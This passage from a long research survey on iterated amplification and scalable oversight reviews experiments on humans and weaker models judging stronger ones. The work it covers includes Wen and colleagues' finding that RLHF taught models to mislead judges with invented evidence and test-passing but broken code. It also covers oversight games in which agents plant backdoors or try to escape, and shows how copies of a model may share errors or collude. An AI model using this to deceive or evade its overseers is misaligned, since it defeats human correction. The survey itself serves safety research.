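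Christiano and colleagues' paper suggests the reply that the group can be slow and has to do only a little better than one copy. This answers any objection based on Ought's slow reading sessions. It is a weaker answer to Wentworth, because a small average gain may come entirely from questions that split easily. X would then improve on those and stay bad at the rest, and H would need answers to both kinds to answer a larger question. Ought's film trial didn't clearly show even a small gain from adding a second level. Wu and colleagues offer some support for splitting up tasks, since people who hadn't read the books trained a model that produced a few good summaries of them.

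Wentworth also points to companies and other institutions, where coordination takes a great deal of effort. He expects HCH to have the same trouble because it consists of imitated people. Wei Dai objected that economists attribute most of this inefficiency to conflicting interests, such as employees' reasons to exaggerate their own contributions. He asked why HCH couldn't overcome it, given that copies of one person want the same thing and can supply unlimited labour at almost no cost.

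Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Even when nobody is selfish, a group has to work out which person's contribution led to a result and how much each request burdens the others. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic where the housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection. They saved most of that time by letting everyone do as they liked if they paid the house a set price for the risk. Dai agreed that getting this information takes work, but doubted that this matters much when labour is unlimited.

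The 41-person relay supports Wentworth on this point, because the wrong line survived even though the players had no evident reason to work against one another. But they were strangers of very different ability, and copies of one agent would at least know how the others tend to think. The misread proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* gives him clearer support, because one model did all the summarising and no conflict of interest could have caused the error.

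Wentworth also worries about which sub-answers people choose to pass on. Somebody deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is compelling, the next person passes it up, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, many such messages compete, and the ones people find hardest to ignore reach the top, even if everyone involved means well. One participant suggested letting the workers run experiments, so that a compelling but false message would more often fail a test. Ought's arguments had about four steps each, far too few to show whether this selection happens.

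A defender of iterated amplification argued that it could work even if nobody ever demonstrates it with people. Hard problems may need trees of sub-questions much larger than any group of volunteers can answer. Ought had also deliberately chosen ambitious tasks, where success would have supported a case for safety but failure would prove little. Others in the discussion preferred to study existing institutions, which offer far more evidence than a few experiments. But companies seldom record which sub-question someone misjudged, whereas Ought published every step of its film arguments, with each judge's estimate and explanation.

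## Experiments in which people judge with AI help

Ought's judges worked only with sub-claims and quotations that other people had chosen. In later trials, language models helped the judges, which is closer to iterated amplification, where H works with copies of X. The usual design is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. The participants lack knowledge of the subject, such as surgery or the plot of a long story. They judge answers with the model's help, and the researchers compare their judgments with the experts' answers, which serve as ground truth.

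### The person alone and the model alone

Researchers can compare the participants' accuracy with what they achieve unaided and with what the model achieves by itself. Beating the unaided person shows only that the model knows something useful, since anyone could do it by copying a better model's answers. Beating the model alone is harder, and it is what iterated amplification needs, because the method assumes that Amplify(X) is more accurate than X. The person's gain over the model is

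P(person right, model wrong) − P(person wrong, model right).

The first term counts the model's mistakes that the person corrects, and the second counts the right answers that the person spoils.

With a model's help, people can become more accurate on average while correcting fewer of the model's mistakes, as Bridgers (2024) explained in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's work on helping human raters. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and people working alone get 60% right, both on those 80 questions and on the 20 the model gets wrong. With the model's help, they get 90% of the 80 right but only 20% of the other 20. Their overall accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, but they now correct four of the model's mistakes instead of 12. They would have scored 80% by copying all of the model's answers.

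### An early success that copying could explain

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it. They thought participants succeeded by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

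People who answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest can outscore both themselves alone and the model alone, without noticing any of the model's mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 55. The model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses the model's answers for the 60 questions they don't know, they score 40 + 36 = 76, but they also accept all 24 of the model's wrong answers to those questions. As the model improves, there are fewer questions that the person can answer and the model can't, so the advantage over the model alone disappears.

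The transcripts fit this explanation for one of the two tests, a set of factual questions. Participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. A repeat of the study with a stronger model showed the same pattern. People probably also talk longer about questions they find hard, so the correlation doesn't prove the explanation. The other test was about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed, so participants could seldom know the answer already, and accuracy didn't vary with the length of the conversation.

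### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would be little help. They gave each of 192 people four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question GPT-3.5 freely, and their instructions included the questioning tactics that Bowman and colleagues had recommended. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

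The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. Participants found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. But an accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

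The 72 corrections overstate the participants' skill, because in 20 of them GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. So some people can find a model's errors by questioning it, at least when the model is as weak as GPT-3.5.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, against 69% for the other half, a difference too small to count as an overall benefit. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer. They also did better when that answer was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

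They also tested whether a model could learn to question itself as the participants had. For each participant, they showed GPT-3.5 one of the person's conversations, told it to imitate the person's strategy, and gave it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. None of the 192 participants' strategies raised its score by the 10 percentage points needed for a bonus. The best reached 84.9%, but the highest of 192 scores would be partly due to luck. In iterated amplification, H' also has to learn H's way of asking questions, but from far more examples than one conversation.

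### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from the same fields as follows:

1. They gave a probability for each option.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. (It was right on 75% of the questions.)
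3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into that particular answer. This group got 73% right and the other group 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Neither group beat the 75% that anyone could get by copying.

On average, the research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Many participants found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as evidence that it was right. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

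It can be reasonable to become slightly more confident in an answer after looking for objections and finding none. Suppose that 20 minutes of research finds an objection to 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer should become 78% confident after finding no objection and 43% confident after finding one. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to 71%. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they overrated the evidence from their searches. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In an overseer, this would be a systematic error, which voting would not remove.

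GPT-4's research guidance was also only moderately good. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts thought 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those it had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A copy of X that can't detect its own mistake may be equally poor at telling H where to look for it.

Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to these simple forms of help and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. The participants were not experts, and both models are now old. But a stronger model would also raise the baseline, because people would do better by just copying its answers.

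### Debate against a consultant who flips a coin

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that people judged more accurately when they saw a debate than when they saw a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more capable models, but less accurate when the consultants were, because judges agreed with the stronger consultants more often.

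In these trials the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study, and it resembles an adviser working against the judge. But a judge who always agrees with the consultant then scores only 50%. If a model picks the right answer 90% of the time when it is free to choose, a judge who always agrees with it would score 90%. So a debate that brings judges to 80% beats consultancy in the trials, but is less accurate than accepting the answer the model would freely choose.

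In open consultancy, the model chooses which side to argue. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which any oversight method beat open consultancy. It is the relevant comparison for a model that usually tries to answer correctly. If a copy of X might be trying to mislead H, the coin-flip version is more informative, because copying the model's answers is then unsafe however high its average score.

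### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a setting in which people and a model together beat the model alone. They asked people to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers. A fact-checking model searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%.

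On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model was right 60.5% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people judge the sentences the model was unsure about. Showing the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, warns that such over-reliance could cancel the benefit of having a person involved. Showing only search results and selected quotations worked better. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's hidden verdict was right, and did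 not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. A one-round debate, with the model arguing for both verdicts, neither helped nor hurt.

Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people who had seen the evidence judged the 280 uncertain sentences. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because those people could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the unaided raters behind the 89.3% figure were from the first round. By the last round, the accuracy of unaided individuals on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the evidence no longer helped. Showing people the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall.

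Combining verdicts in this way also leaves the model's confident mistakes uncorrected. By the figures above, the model made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. People never saw these sentences, so more than half of the model's mistakes could not be corrected. H would miss a systematic error that X makes confidently for the same reason.

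### Beyond fact-checking

Rishub Jain, a joint first author of that paper, later led two studies of other tasks, with much less encouraging results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared GPT-5 mini with more than 420 people on questions about expert knowledge, long texts and deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the people's majority vote got 49.9%. Combining the two by confidence gave 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain over the model alone. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

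Xu and colleagues also had the model split its least certain questions into an average of nearly nine sub-tasks each and pass the sub-tasks it was unsure of to people. This resembles amplification with the roles reversed, since the model chose the sub-questions. Splitting the questions improved accuracy on search questions and long stories, though with only 122 questions across eight sets of tasks, the figures for any one set are rough. It didn't help on the deception tasks. Given a conversation about gardening, the model made sub-tasks about the gardening advice but none to check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so even correct answers to every sub-task would have left that question unanswered.

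*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the larger follow-up, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions. Panels of three people got 62.5% right, and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3% right. On 12.7% of the questions the panel was right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. The people's errors were less correlated with Sonnet's (0.41) than a Gemini model's errors were (0.60), which suggests that a person can be a more independent check than a second model.

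The panels lost much of that independence when models helped them. In one condition, people chose from up to three candidate answers by Sonnet, shown in random order. In another, Gemini split the question into sub-tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The panels' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%, but they corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes.

| Help given | Change in accuracy when the model was right (percentage points) | Change when the model was wrong |
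|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, within chance |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, within chance |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Sub-tasks with suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

On one set of tasks, people judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Unaided panels recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans as unsafe, but panels choosing between candidate answers recognised 81.2%. People given sub-tasks often had little left to work out. In one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers, so people mostly reviewed those answers.

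Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't prove that the help caused the differences. They also tried many ways of predicting when to trust the panel over the model. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, even the rule that did best on the test questions averaged 0.3 points below always using the better of the two. This is a serious difficulty for iterated amplification. H can know things that X doesn't, but to use X's answers H has to see them, and the training targets may then include mistakes by X that H alone would have caught.

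### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The models in these trials had not been trained against the people who judged them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model is trained to win approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of training on scores.

Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They had observed that people check code by running two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another. Then 35 human judges rated the answers about texts and 10 rated the programs, without knowing which were produced before training and which after.

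| Training reward | Wrong answers that judges accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers about long texts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chat preferences, tested on long texts | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. They learned to invent plausible evidence and stop contradicting themselves on the texts, and to write tangled code that passed the judges' own tests on the programs. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

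Flaws in the reward caused the result, not reinforcement learning itself or a lack of effort by judges. A model trained by reinforcement learning on true correctness became more accurate and misled judges far less often. Judges spent slightly longer on programs from the model trained on the flawed reward, and wrote more tests for them. A detector that reads a network's internal activity did little better than guessing here, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write bad code.

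This is good evidence that training on scores favours outputs that exploit a person's systematic errors, as predicted earlier. But the models were small, and the judges had no AI help and only three minutes per text and ten per program. An amplified overseer could still be misled in this way unless the help exposes the errors that training favours.

### Review outside the laboratory

In practice, an overseer also has to check many outputs. Judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues took about nine minutes per program and still misjudged 46% of the trained model's programs. At that speed, checking 1,000 programs would take about 155 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

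According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, and no known research on extending human oversight to the amounts of code and experimental work that automated AI research produces. It's therefore hard to tell how far the laboratory findings apply to people who review AI work all day.

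*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. It also points to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to ask for the person's judgement first. Recchia and colleagues did ask for probabilities before showing GPT-4's answer, and their participants still grew more confident in its mistakes. Most of them knew little about the subject, so they may not have been confident enough in their first judgement to stick to it. A programmer reviewing code in a familiar system might do better.

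### What a right verdict can hide

Most of these experiments score a verdict only as right or wrong. When a question has two options, a judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason and still be scored as right. For example, judges who find the real flaw in 40% of wrong answers and guess at random on the rest will reject about 70% of wrong answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that the score alone therefore gives less confidence that a method will work on harder problems.

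If judges in a debate become less accurate as questions get harder, they may be struggling to follow the arguments, or debaters on both sides may be winning with false claims. In the second case, training would reward dishonesty. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right by counting correct verdicts. *FindTheFlaws* therefore provides long solutions in which experts have marked or described the errors, so that researchers can check whether a judge found the real one. Part of the collection consists of arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misdescribe its errors.

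A quiz also leaves out part of the overseer's job, because somebody has already chosen the questions, listed the possible answers and established which are correct. H has to decide what to ask about the two transit designs, notice what is missing and weigh the replies, sometimes with no right answer to compare against. Separate questions also don't test whether H can combine related evidence, such as the ten papers that all rely on one theory. Finally, sandwiching experiments need experts who know the answers, so they can't include the questions that iterated amplification is meant for, which people can't yet settle.

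## Experiments in which models check models

Human judgements are slow to collect, so many researchers give the overseer's job to a weaker language model. They can then run the same test thousands of times and see how the result changes with a slightly stronger overseer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) adds that people find it harder to spot models' mistakes as the models improve, so developers may leave more of the checking to models anyway.

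A weak model makes mistakes mostly because it knows less or reasons less well than the agent, while a person can know a great deal and still trust every forecast with a narrow margin of error. A model's mistakes may also resemble the agent's more closely than a person's would, as Shi and colleagues found with Gemini and Sonnet. These experiments can therefore show how oversight depends on differences in ability, but they show much less about systematic human error.

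### Rating the overseer and the agent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an agent that is working against it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is O and the agent's is A, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10ᵈ), where d = (A − O)/400.

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below the agent wins one game in 11.

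Every model gets two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as agent, because catching a deception takes different skills from carrying one out. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise steadily with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. Ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern.

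| Game | What the overseer must do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success when the agent is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate fault in a program | Both sides improve, agents faster | 10.0% |
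| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | Overseers improve, agents don't | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate would be right 50% of the time, while a player who acts at random in the other three games almost never wins, so Debate's much higher figure is not directly comparable with theirs. Success generally falls as the agent gets stronger, and in Debate it levels off at about 50%.

These percentages are calculated from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to their results. The general ratings of their models ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no overseer faced an agent 400 points above it. The lines also don't always show why agents did better. In Backdoor Code, stronger agents did better because more of their faults worked, but overseers found the working faults of stronger agents just as easily as those of weaker ones. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether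 the AI had escaped. All the agents misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and overseeing an agent whose training has given it aims of its own may be quite different.

### Many small steps or one large one

A developer could avoid a large difference in ability between overseer and overseen model by moving in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and iterated amplification follows a similar plan over its rounds of training.

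Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. Let g be the total difference in general ability that the chain has to cover, and let b be the advantage, in rating points, that an overseer has over an agent of the same general ability. With n equal steps, the whole chain succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10ᵈ)ⁿ, where d = (g/n − b)/400.

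For a total difference of 400 points, this gives:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability (points) | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer but add more games that it could lose. If the overseer has no advantage when the two sides are equally able, one large step is best, though it is unlikely to succeed. If the advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches the total difference divided by about 174, or roughly nine steps for a difference of 1,500 points.

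The success rates for the four games are already based on the best number of steps, so taking smaller steps would not raise them. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a limited range of differences, but beyond that range a single step is best again, because the agents improve faster than the overseers.

In iterated amplification, the overseer is supposed to gain its advantage by splitting a question into parts and putting them to copies of the agent. None of the overseers that Engels and colleagues tested did this. If this help adds only a few points, the first row of the table is a fair guide, and many small rounds would do worse than one large one.

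The calculation also assumes that each step either succeeds or fails completely, and that a model that passes is fully trustworthy. An agent trained by a fallible overseer may pass and still have learned some of the overseer's mistakes, which would make it a worse overseer at the next step. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, and they acknowledge that links between steps could make errors grow or shrink. Developers may also have to repeat the whole process for each new generation of systems. If it fails 10% of the time, the chance that it has never failed drops below half at the seventh generation.

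### Two models that try to agree

The judges in Debate had to choose between two models that would never concede. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the models change their minds instead. Their procedure borrows from human mediation:

1. Two strong models answer a question independently. If they disagree, they begin a discussion.
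2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each says how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the discussion and gives a verdict.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the two models follow instructions and reason honestly, and they say that debate and their own method are similarly vulnerable to a model that doesn't. They also assume that the judge will almost always accept an answer on which both models agree, and that a judge with no ability can only guess between two competing answers. Given these assumptions, they prove that if the models' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right, a weak enough judge does at least as well with their method as with debate.

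The experiment tested the method on 620 cases from three sets of very hard exam questions, and included only cases where exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer.

| Who or what decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| The judge after two separate opinions | 57.0% |
| The judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
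| The better model of each pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. But a judge who always followed the better model would have done better, so the method fails the test of beating the model alone. The result depended on which models were paired. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 reached 67.6%, slightly above the 64.9% Kimi K2 scored alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 56.5%, well below Claude's 64.4%.

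A judge may not know which model is better, so Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model was right about half the time. A judge who always followed the same model would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% over the 12 combinations, which is better evidence that the discussion itself helps. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set, where discussions between GPT-4o and Claude led to the right answer only about 35% of the time. In those discussions, the model that started out right was more likely to be talked out of its answer than to persuade the other.

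The judge contributed very little. The two models agreed in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The models were usually confident when they agreed on a wrong answer, so their confidence gave little warning. Jiang and colleagues present the judge's small role as an advantage, since a weak judge has less to get wrong. With stronger judges, the advantage disappeared and debate did about three percentage points better.

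The method is risky for an overseer who supplies training targets. If H accepts whatever two copies of X agree on, X trains on its own conclusions, and H's judgement has almost no effect on them. The method also starts only when the models disagree, so it can't correct a wrong answer that both copies begin with. Its value depends on how often that happens.

### How often models make the same mistake

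Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answer a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other 349 models and about 12,000 questions. On the first, where each question had three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

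This matters for voting even when some models are right. If two voters out of three are wrong, they outvote the right answer only if they give the same wrong one. They do so 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as by chance.

Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did models built on the same architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has described any connection between the two models.

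Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues designed a measure that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. κ was higher in the more accurate groups, so those models' mistakes were more alike.

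Agreement was even stronger on a test of legal knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models and shared mistakes probably both lowered the vote's score. But someone without the answers would not know which model was best, or which one to believe when they disagreed.

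### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also distort a model's judgement of other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. A wrong answer then counts as right if the judge made the same mistake, and a right answer counts as wrong if the judge got the question wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. An agent trained on such a judge's scores would be penalised for correct answers the judge got wrong and, like the human simulator, rewarded for repeating the judge's mistakes.

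Goel and colleagues found the same tendency when the judge had to assess written answers without a key. Nine models judged 39 others' answers to exam questions, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

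They caution that this is a correlation. To show that similarity causes the bias, they would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do. Both groups also measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and models might differ more in long written answers.

Neither group measured agreement between copies of one model, but it should be higher than between different models, because copies share their weights. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found that one model's answers to a task vary little, that changing the prompt or adding randomness doesn't solve this, and that training on human ratings makes the answers vary even less. If X gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, a majority of three copies will give that answer 97% of the time. In iterated amplification, X also learns from an overseer helped by earlier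 copies of X, so even an agent from an earlier round is unlikely to be a very independent check.

A developer could have another company's model check X. Goel and colleagues found that models show less favouritism towards models less similar to themselves, so this should help somewhat, as should a person's judgement. They also found that a strong student gains more from a weak teacher when the two make different mistakes. However, if the trend they measured continues, different companies' models will become less useful for checking one another as they improve.

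### A million easy steps and 168 harder ones

Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model complete more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi without an error by voting on each move, which seems to conflict with all this. Their method requires the model to have a good chance of producing the right move at every step, with no wrong move more likely than the right one, but it does not require fully independent errors.

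The puzzle meets both conditions unusually well. The rules and the strategy stay the same throughout, and the position of the disks contains everything the model needs for its next move. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers in the wrong format before counting votes, because a model that gets the format wrong may also be confused about the move. They hoped this would remove some of the errors that copies share.

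As in the tree of 40 questions, voting at each step works far better than voting on finished answers. With an error rate of 0.1% per move, only about one attempt in 22,000 would complete a block of 10,000 moves without a mistake, so voting on whole blocks would take an enormous number of attempts.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried nearly the same method on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces have to swap places along a line. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for 12 pieces on each side. The models again had the winning strategy, and each call produced one move. Although this puzzle is thousands of times shorter than the million-move one, o4-mini could not reliably solve it with more than 11 pieces on each side.

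In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few, where the model kept making the same mistake. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely, because voters choose the same wrong move more often than the right one. If a model chooses the right move 40% of the time and one particular wrong move otherwise, the right move wins only 23% of the time when winning requires a three-vote lead, and less than 2% of the time when it requires a ten-vote lead.

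An average error rate would not reveal this problem. Suppose a model solving a 168-move puzzle is always right on 166 moves and right 40% of the time on the other two. Its average error rate is 0.7%, which voting could easily handle if the errors were spread evenly. Because the errors all fall on two moves, the model completes the puzzle in 16% of attempts without voting and in about 5% when voting requires a lead of three.

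### Giving each copy a little more to work with

Splitting the work into single moves prevents an early mistake from confusing the model later. But a model that receives a wrong position can't notice the error, because it has no earlier moves to compare the position with. Ought's judges had a similar difficulty when they saw two quotations without the rest of the review.

Pushkin and Abbé compared several ways of dividing the work. Models generally did worse when asked for the whole solution at once than when asked for one move at a time. GPT-5.2 was an exception. On larger puzzles, it did better when each call could produce any number of moves, apparently because it could start from an easy position and carry on correctly through a hard one.

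Their own method uses small steps most of the time and larger ones where the copies disagree. It first asks several copies for the next move and accepts a unanimous answer. If the answers differ, it asks for eight moves in a row, starting from both the current position and the one before. The copies then vote on the move where these sequences overlap, until one choice leads by three votes. Planning ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves but more accurate on the hardest, and with this method o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side.

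An overseer could use disagreement in the same way, giving copies more context only on sub-questions where their answers conflict. This would take much less computation than giving every copy the full problem. But the method doesn't recheck wrong answers that all the copies agree on, so it works best when a model's errors are common but not universal. In the puzzle, a copy that plans ahead can correct itself when it reaches an impossible position, but a copy that overestimates ridership may never reach a contradiction.

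Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, which suggests that a mixed group might do better than copies of one model. This is more encouraging than the results on exam questions, perhaps because those often have a tempting wrong answer that many models could have learned from similar texts, while puzzle positions don't. But Pushkin and Abbé tested only four models, and a developer would have to measure how much the errors overlap on the kinds of question the overseer handles.

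### Whether different safety methods would fail together

Developers could also combine iterated amplification with other safety methods, hoping that one will work where another fails, which engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide.

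Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as AI systems colluding or developers being unwilling to pay for safety. They concluded that training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses, because all three add a similar kind of training to a model that has already learned most of its abilities. Using all three together would therefore protect developers less than using three methods with different weaknesses.

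Iterated amplification does well in this comparison, with only two weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table. It is expensive, because a person has to split up the tasks, and the trained agent may behave dangerously in situations unlike its training. But Dung and Mai write in their text that copies working on different sub-questions may deceive people or collude, while their table marks the method as free of both problems. If the text is right, the method has four weaknesses.

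Two other favourable entries depend on how developers use the method. Dung and Mai think it avoids emergent misalignment because the agent learns its abilities from the overseer and not from a large body of text beforehand. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The agents in 2018 did learn this way, starting from random answers, but a developer who starts from an existing language model would lose this protection. Dung and Mai also say that the difficulty of judging answers is not relevant to the method. That difficulty matters when the amplified overseer scores answers, and even an overseer who only supplies examples has to decide which sub-answers to believe.

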